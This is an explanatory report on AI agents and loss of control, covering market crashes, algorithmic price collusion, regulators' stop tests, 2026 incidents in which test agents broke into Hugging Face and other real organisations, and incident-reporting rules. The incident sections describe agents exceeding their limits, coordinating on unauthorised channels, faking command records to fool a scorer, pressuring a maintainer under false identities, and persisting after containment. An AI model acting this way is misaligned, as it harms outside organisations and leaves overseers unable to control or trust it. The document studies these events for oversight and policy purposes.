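The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) reports that software companies' shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, as investors worried that AI tools would replace their products. Investors also began to worry about lenders. Private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through banks, had over $500 billion in loans to online software firms by the end of 2025, or 19% of their direct lending. Shares in a group of listed private credit lenders fell by about 10%, and those most exposed to software did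 about 5 percentage points worse than the least exposed.

The companies themselves had barely changed. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* found that short-term forecasts of software companies' earnings growth rose throughout February, and suggested that the stock market might be "repricing business models faster than disruption is arriving."

A modest change in expectations can cause a fall of this size. Suppose a software company will pay its shareholders $5 a share next year, and investors require a return of 9% and expect payments to grow by 5% a year. The share is worth 5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $125. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3.5%, it is worth 5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.035) = $91, which is 27% less, even though the company has lost no customers and next year's payment is the same.

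Citrini Research published a memo describing a potential AI-driven crash on Sunday 22 February. The next day the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by over 800 points, or less than 2%, and TheStreet Pro called the memo the primary reason. Software, payments and delivery companies did worst. Kawa writes in *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* that the memo focused attention on how many companies AI might hurt. But according to another article in TheStreet Pro, most of the financial media spent the day blaming uncertainty over President Trump's tariffs, and the tariffs did contribute. Since both may have affected prices that day, the fall alone can't show how much each mattered.

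In both episodes, people changed their minds about what companies were worth. Trading programs carried out many of the sales, as usual, but there is no sign that any did something its owner hadn't intended. Anyone who sold at the lower prices took a real loss, and a long slump in private credit could lead to job losses. Still, the memo would have been just as frightening if AI progress had stopped the day before. A fall in share prices shows that investors expect disruption, but they may be wrong about it.

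### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's sales would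 double from 4,500 to 9,000, even with no increase in real buyers.

As prices fell, many firms' systems paused automatically, and buyers almost disappeared. Some shares sold for a penny. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to return, and prices recovered even though the original program was still selling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

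The 2010 flash crash also involved some misuse. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty to charges that included misleading other traders by placing large orders he intended to cancel. Prosecutors said he had done this on the day of the crash, but how much he contributed to it is still disputed.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes without any such outside trigger. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an abandoned program, which was still on the eighth server. That program was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the program kept sending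 orders. It made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. Knight eventually stopped the system, but investors had to rescue the company within days.

Both events were fast and costly, and neither involved goal independence. The selling program in 2010 followed a badly chosen instruction exactly. Knight's old program only ran the code its programmers had written, and it didn't resist being stopped. People also had a clear way to regain control in both cases, although Knight's staff took 45 minutes to find theirs. The size and speed of a market loss are therefore poor guides to whether an AI system has escaped control, and how the loss stopped is more informative. The futures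 exchange could halt trading without knowing which program was at fault or why, while Knight was trying to diagnose the fault before it shut the program down.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing algorithms are harder to classify, because some have found a harmful strategy that nobody requested. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated competing firms that used simple learning programs to set their prices. Each program tried different prices, recorded the profit from each, and gradually came to favour the most profitable ones. The programs were told only to maximise their own firm's profit, and they couldn't communicate with each other.

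With two firms, the programs usually earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a single monopoly. If competition would earn the firms $100 and a monopoly $200, they would earn $170 to $190. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its own price too, which made the first cut unprofitable. Over the next few rounds, both returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish price-cutting, which is how human cartels deter members from undercutting the agreed price.

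Large language models can collude on prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed models to set prices for long-run profit. The models soon reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high prices went. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs in simulated financial markets also learned to hold back from competing with each other, and made larger profits at other investors' expense.

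Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and couldn't see whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

This would count as goal independence if a company had told its agent not to coordinate with competitors and the agent did so anyway, because the agent would be pursuing an approved aim, profit, by a method the owner had forbidden. Without such an instruction, the case falls just short. Nobody approved the method, but it may not break competition law, which in most countries prohibits agreements between firms. Programs that merely react to each other's prices may not have made an agreement.

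The owner can easily correct the programs by setting a new price at any time, but has little reason to when profits are up, and may not know why they are up. A regulator could find out by repeating the researchers' test, ordering one firm to cut its price briefly and watching how its rivals' agents respond. High prices alone would be weak evidence, because costs or demand could explain them.

### What regulators monitor

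Financial regulators have mostly tracked how widely firms use AI and how those firms might fail together. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms in Britain said they used AI. About 55% of the reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents, so the fully autonomous share has probably risen.

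In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that many firms could rely on similar models, which might all sell at once. It also warned that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and take actions that make one more likely. This second risk is closer to loss of control, because the model would be using a method its owner hadn't approved, and a bank would probably forbid it if it knew.

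The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, reviewed how they monitor AI in October 2025. It found that most authorities were at an early stage and lacked consistent data. The indicators it discussed cover firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers, similar behaviour across markets, cyberattacks and the quality of firms' own checks. These are sensible measures of how bad a disruption could be, but they don't show whether a trading or payment agent stops when told to.

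Many of the tools needed to measure whether automated systems stop on command already exist. European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill" function, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and to record which algorithm was responsible for each order. A regulator could use these records to compare the time of a stop command with the time of the algorithm's last order. The equivalent test for payments is whether an agent attempts any after its owner has withdrawn its permission.

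| Observation after a stop command | Innocent explanation | How far it points to active loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Orders arrive for a fraction of a second | They were already on their way | Hardly at all |
| The agent keeps sending new orders for minutes | A software fault, as at Knight | Weakly |
| The exchange blocks the agent, and its orders arrive through another account | A backup connection that the firm set up in advance | Fairly strongly, if nobody set one up |
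| The agent changes its own limits or disables the kill function | An employee gave it permission to | Strongly, if nobody did |

Market-wide halts provide less information about an agent's behaviour. When the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, American exchanges stop trading in shares for 15 minutes, and even a disobedient agent can't trade there. This makes the halts good protection, but they would reveal disobedience only if the agent tried to get around them, for instance by trading on a market that was still open. Regulators should therefore count rejected orders as well as completed trades.

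Regulators could require firms to stop their agents at random times during ordinary trading, without giving the agents any sign that it was a drill. Waiting for real emergencies would produce very little data. There seems to be no public series of results from tests like this.

Stopping every AI agent at once would show whether markets had become as dependent on them as a bank that has dismissed all its loan officers. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading pause halted the fall in prices because other buyers were ready to return. Exchanges could check whether such buyers still exist by measuring how much it costs to sell a large block of shares while the agents are switched off.

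## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

Regulators have published hardly any tests of whether agents stop on command, so the best real-world evidence about control comes from incidents in which agents did something nobody had told them to do. To compare these incidents, we need to know what task the agent had, what limit it crossed, who directed it, whether people could stop it, how long they took to notice, and what damage it did. Damage is the least useful of these for judging control. The incidents below were all far too small to affect employment or output figures.

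### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company used an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Under the instructions, any other method would count as failure.

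Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 ÷ 7/700).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which some AI agents, from 8 July, reached both the internet and each other, although they weren't supposed to do either. The report is based on six days that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

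OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share joined the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established there when the attack began took part in the attack. Whether an agent attacked seems to have depended mostly on whether it had found the board, although the agents that found it were usually already looking for a way to cheat.

No person directed the attack. The agents gave each other assignments, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool and believes they carried the habit over to an unapproved channel.

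Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that actually alerted one.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Much of the activity had already stopped early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR couldn't establish. OpenAI could have stopped the attack at any point by ending the tests, but it didn't know the attack was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs:

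| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using a shared software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
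| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the store | OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

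OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since a team first saw an agent breaking the rules.

The victim noticed much sooner but couldn't tell what kind of event it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly concluded that an AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company didn't know which model was involved, and it reported the matter to law enforcement, as it would have done if criminals had sent the agents. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That rate of more than 160 an hour is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether anybody had ordered it. The answer came from OpenAI, whose staff found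 credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, which is a form of reward hacking. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

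Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for using the wrong method. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the data, without the attack.

Of the 100 agents METR examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Most agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to. The labels are uncertain because METR had them assigned by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and lacked time to check them carefully.

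METR's account is more worrying for control because an agent that learns to fool the scorer could spoil every test result, whereas stealing an answer spoils only one. Developers rely on tests to find out what their models can do. Agents also learned to fake the record of the commands they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small experiments with this. Nearly all of this effort was aimed at the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

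Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results, because the information would help the other agents. It is hard to explain this as pursuing the assigned task by forbidden means, since these agents were giving up on the task. Nobody had approved helping other agents cheat. But the sacrifice was often small. One agent expected to be disqualified anyway and reasoned that its own prospects were already "near zero".

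OpenAI's training probably contributed to this behaviour. The company found cases in which agents had gained unauthorised access during training and been rewarded for it, and this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model.

### Anthropic's models and the three organisations

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

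Anthropic's models compromised the systems of real organisations during a test in which their task was to break into fictional targets. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

The damage varied. According to the Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts and then stopped.

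Anthropic didn't stop the intrusions because it didn't know about them. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) dates the earliest to April, about three months before Anthropic found them, and says that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either. A wider search later identified a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information. Anthropic says all four happened in tests built by the same partner, and that the search found nothing else as severe.

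Opus 4.7's intrusion looks more like a mistake than defiance, because the model seems to have believed that the real company it attacked was the invented one it had been told to attack. But the internal model's retreat suggests that a model could sometimes detect that something was wrong, which makes the mistake a weaker excuse for the other models. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as giving both explanations, blaming a "failure of operational security" and conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

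### AISI's tests and later disclosures

In July, AISI intentionally gave AI agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, and some went beyond the task to act against real projects and people. Because the access was intentional, misconfiguration can't explain these actions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

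In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No one had told the agent to do this. The maintainer refused, and AISI, which published its findings on 4 August, found no resulting harm. Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, which mostly tried to fool software, this one tried to deceive a particular person.

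Developers were slow to disclose other cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

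A developer may have stopped the agent long before disclosing the incident, so late disclosure doesn't necessarily mean late detection. But until the victim learns of the breach, from someone else or on its own, it can't search for anything the agent left behind.

The Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier. After its context (the text it works from) was reset, an AI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the scripts or sent an email, so it caused no damage. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection, but isn't sure.

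This near miss may be the closest any recorded incident comes to showing an agent with an aim of its own, because secretly copying someone's email isn't an obvious shortcut to an ordinary task. In an earlier example of the same kind, researchers working with ROME, an agent built on one of Alibaba's models, reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Still, the email script is weak evidence of a settled aim, since the agent never ran it and the developer can't explain why the agent wrote it.

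### A directed attack and an accidental deletion

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that looked to its victims much like the Hugging Face attack. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group split the work into small tasks and told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

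Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts over about ten days. This was misuse, because people set the aim and Claude worked toward it. The agents had nearly as much operational autonomy as those at Hugging Face, so the share of the work done by AI would not have distinguished the two cases. The agents' instructions did distinguish them, and Anthropic could read the instructions in this case because the attackers gave them through its service.

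An ordinary malfunction can be just as destructive for the person affected. In July 2025 a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the last. The user could have stopped the agent at any time and soon discovered that the files were gone. The agent did not try to hide the loss and said that it had failed completely.

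If the folder had existed, the files would have survived. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, persisted when conditions changed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised software store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages and were using it to look for ways to cheat. This persistence is better evidence of goal independence than the damage the agents did, because a simple fault would probably have disappeared with the system that caused it.

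### What the counts can show

By AISI's figures, one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. Anthropic's first review found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs, or one run in about 23,500. The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, but this ratio is not a valid measure of the agents' relative obedience.

AISI gave its agents internet access and removed some safeguards to see what they could do. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the model no way to reach an outside system, so those runs don't show whether it would have broken into one. If only 600 of the runs had been online, for example, the break-in rate among those would have been 1%.

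Neither figure measures how often the products people use fail. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym when run with the software and instructions of its commercial products. The same reduction would lower AISI's rate from one run in 12 to about one in 1,200. But these experiments tested a failure OpenAI already knew about, and its safeguards may work less well on an unfamiliar one.

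Tests exaggerate how often agents misbehave in normal use, but misbehavior in normal use is also more likely to go unnoticed. Testers record everything an agent does and can search the records later, as Anthropic did, while most ordinary users have no such record and no reason to look.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, just above the previous record of 10.5 in March. Over 30 days, those rates give about 339 and 315 incidents. If incidents happen independently, two such totals would typically differ by about 26 by chance, so the difference of 24 may mean nothing. The centre tracks reported incidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all made their disclosures during that month, which probably made people more inclined to report others. More people were also using agents, and if the number of users triples while reports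 double, reports per user fall by a third.

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, keeps a much shorter list. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list contained 59 cases by 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. That is about four a month, compared with the centre's 339, so the two organisations are clearly counting different things. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version, which an outsider would need to repeat the test with the same model.

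Manifold found a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and the disclosure, but this figure depends on which action is counted as the first. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack 10 days after the agents broke in, and 74 days after 8 May, when an agent first tried to get around its limits through the software store. The median may also be too low, because the list leaves out incidents disclosed after 30 October. An incident from late September, for example, could be included only if the company disclosed it within about five weeks.

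### Whether these were losses of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," according to the Hindustan Times. He said that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, then come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

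On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research environment, which the company had to rebuild. OpenAI says that a different model, in a separate test, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to gain access. That may be more troubling than a return by the same agents, because one model's break-in can help another long after the first has stopped running.

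Others attribute the incidents more to the tests than to the agents. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent wasn't trying to break things. The employee seems to have been right about the agent's aim, but METR's report, published a month later, shows that many agents understood they were attacking systems outside their task.

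IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The company accepts that its safeguards failed, but also calls the agents' behaviour misaligned. It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

The combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests. People often give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and developers want models that persist and cooperate. Models from Anthropic and Google also broke into real organisations in 2026, in tests that other people had designed.

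If poor isolation was the whole problem, better isolation would solve it. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The events of early July support this view, since OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and the agents found another within two days.

None of these cases meets the working definition of loss of control, because people still had a clear way to regain control once they knew what was happening. Russell's phrase fits only if one operator's temporary loss of control counts. The cases show goal independence in systems that people could still correct. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot", which seems a better description than Russell's.

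### Stopping the agents and noticing them

The best evidence that the models could be corrected is that OpenAI's shutdown worked. On 20 July, its staff stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives.

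But on 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. It was getting little use and may have been harmless, but OpenAI had wrongly believed for six days that everything was off. An agent that wanted to avoid shutdown could exploit that kind of mistake.

OpenAI's earlier pause is weaker evidence of control. OpenAI showed that it could stop its agents when it halted its cybersecurity tests on 5 July. But it restarted the tests two days later, before the people in charge understood that agents had been cooperating and without having dealt with what made the agents dangerous.

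Containment also made the attack harder to explain, because OpenAI restricted access to the main model so tightly that METR couldn't run it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation requires running the models involved and reproducing their behaviour in similar situations. Without that, nobody can say whether the agents would have done something worse given the opportunity. Keeping a copy on an isolated machine that only investigators can use would avoid most of this conflict between containing a model and investigating it.

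Late detection is the strongest evidence against correctability. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents were its own. It could have stopped them in time only by noticing within hours.

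## Official rules for classifying AI incidents

When a company finds that its agents have broken into someone else's computers, the law determines whether the company has to report it and how soon. Most official rules base this on how severe the harm was, which reveals little about whether people were still in control. Guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 is based instead on who directed the agent.

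### Rules that depend on harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published definitions of four terms in 2024:

- An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
- An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.
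- A serious AI incident involves a severe form of one of these harms, such as a death.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope with its own resources.

Under these definitions, an agent that copies itself to servers nobody can find counts only as a hazard until it hurts someone. The definitions also don't require anyone to report incidents or hazards. The OECD keeps a public record of both, but Eurasia Review points out that the record relies on news reports, so it doesn't fully cover failures in private tests.

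The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that this arguably leaves out the Hugging Face break-in, which led to none of these outcomes. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

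Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have two days to file a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches include a model copying out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

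- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

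Under SB 53, a single injury is enough for stolen weights or loss of control to count as an incident. Summaries of the law often give its threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but those figures are part of the definition of a catastrophic risk and don't apply to these two cases. Gomez and colleagues reviewed the law as it stood in April 2026 and found that only the clause on deception can be triggered without confirmed harm.

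Companies in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. Fischer and Presta say that both laws use essentially California's definition, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a quite different definition, which covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request if the episode showed an increased risk of critical harm.

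No federal law clearly requires American companies to report breakouts.

### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title doesn't mean that the agencies think superintelligence has arrived.

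The agencies define a control incident as agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the operator's limits on the task or measures that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The limits can be implicit, so an operator doesn't have to foresee and forbid every bad action. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

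In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. An incident can be both, as at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's servers were the target. A control incident can also occur without hacking, for example if an agent moves machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorised payment.

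The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The email-copying scripts that an OpenAI agent wrote but never ran would probably qualify.

When hidden text on a website tricks an agent into stealing files, the agencies treat the theft as instructed, because an adversary directed it. They do the same when someone has deliberately trained a model to misbehave on receiving a secret signal (a backdoor). Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the exclusion of prompt injection. He has a point about the victims, who have to replace the same passwords whether or not an attacker tricked the agent. But the exclusion is right for working out the cause, because prompt injection is misuse. Such attacks are still cybersecurity incidents, so some guidance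 applies to them.

The exclusion is also limited, because the agencies say only that injected instructions are not the primary cause of a control incident. If an attacker tells an agent to copy one file and the agent then disables its monitoring without being told to, that second action could still count as a control incident.

The definition covers "one or more" agents, so the sensible reading is to treat the agents at Hugging Face as a group. Nobody outside that group gave the order, so this can still count as a control incident even though many of the agents were following assignments from other agents.

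The definition doesn't depend on whether people can regain control, so an agent that oversteps but stops when told to falls into the same category as one that nobody can stop. The agencies expect severity scores to separate such cases, but they list those scores as future work. The definition also leaves out passive loss of control. The bank that dismissed all its loan officers would never record a control incident, because its agents do what the bank asked.

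### Evidence that may be missing

It's hard to prove that nobody directed an agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the evidence the agencies want companies to keep, including the model's weights, saved versions from training, network logs, written reasoning, and actions the software blocked. Companies have to set up most of this recording before anything goes wrong.

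Suppose an agent commits a break-in, and investigators think it equally likely that the agent followed a hidden instruction or acted on its own. They search the saved copies of the web pages the agent read and find no such instruction. If the company saved 90% of the pages, the search had a 90% chance of finding an instruction if there was one, so the probability of a hidden instruction falls from 50% to about 9% (10 ÷ 110). If the company saved only 30%, it falls only to about 41% (70 ÷ 170), and the investigators still can't say whether the break-in was misuse or a control incident.

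Running an AI agent again may not reproduce an incident. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that incidents are difficult to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The agents also must not be able to change the records. The agencies' advice to keep tamper-resistant logs is well founded, because agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to fake the record of commands they had run. The agencies also advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with AI models from a different family. METR's investigation, which came before the guidance, didn't meet this standard because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to label the agents' motives.

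The victim usually has the least evidence, because the agent's instructions are on someone else's computers. Under the American definition, a victim therefore can't classify the incident until the developer comes forward.

### Three cases under the rules

| Rule | Must harm occur? | Does it matter who directed the AI? | Does it matter whether people can regain control? | Does widespread economic loss count? |
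|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No | No | Arguably, as harm to communities |
| OECD hazard | No, plausible harm is enough | No | No | Arguably, if it is plausible |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | No | No | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | No | No | Probably not |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Not as a separate test | Partly, since loss of control counts if it injures someone | Probably not |
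| US control-incident guidance | No | Yes | No, though undermining oversight counts | No |

The differences are easier to see with three cases: the Hugging Face break-in, the espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group directed Claude, and mass layoffs by firms whose AI agents obey them.

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Directed espionage | Mass layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Probably an incident | Probably an incident | Arguable |
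| EU AI Act | Disputed | Depends on the harm | Probably not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered | Probably not covered |
| US guidance | Control incident | Not a control incident | Not a control incident |

Only the US guidance, which is voluntary, distinguishes the break-in from the espionage. The other rules classify them similarly because both were intrusions that stole data and, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody.

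The break-in comes closest to meeting California's definition under the clause on deception, because agents had tried to fool the test's automated scorer. A lawyer for the state could argue that the test was designed to measure hacking rather than provoke deception. But the state would also have to prove that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be much harder.

American hacking law, by contrast, depends on who directed the attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. That fits a spy who sends AI agents to steal files, but Fischer and Presta point out that when agents act by themselves, no one is clearly responsible.

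The layoffs probably fall outside every binding rule in the table. Lost wages aren't property damage in the ordinary sense, and a firm's decision to dismiss people isn't a malfunction of its AI. One possible exception is in the EU, where workers have a right to information and consultation. If an AI system ran a redundancy programme and skipped the consultation, someone might argue that it had breached fundamental rights. But the report would be about the missing consultation, so a firm that consulted properly could dismiss just as many people without reporting anything.

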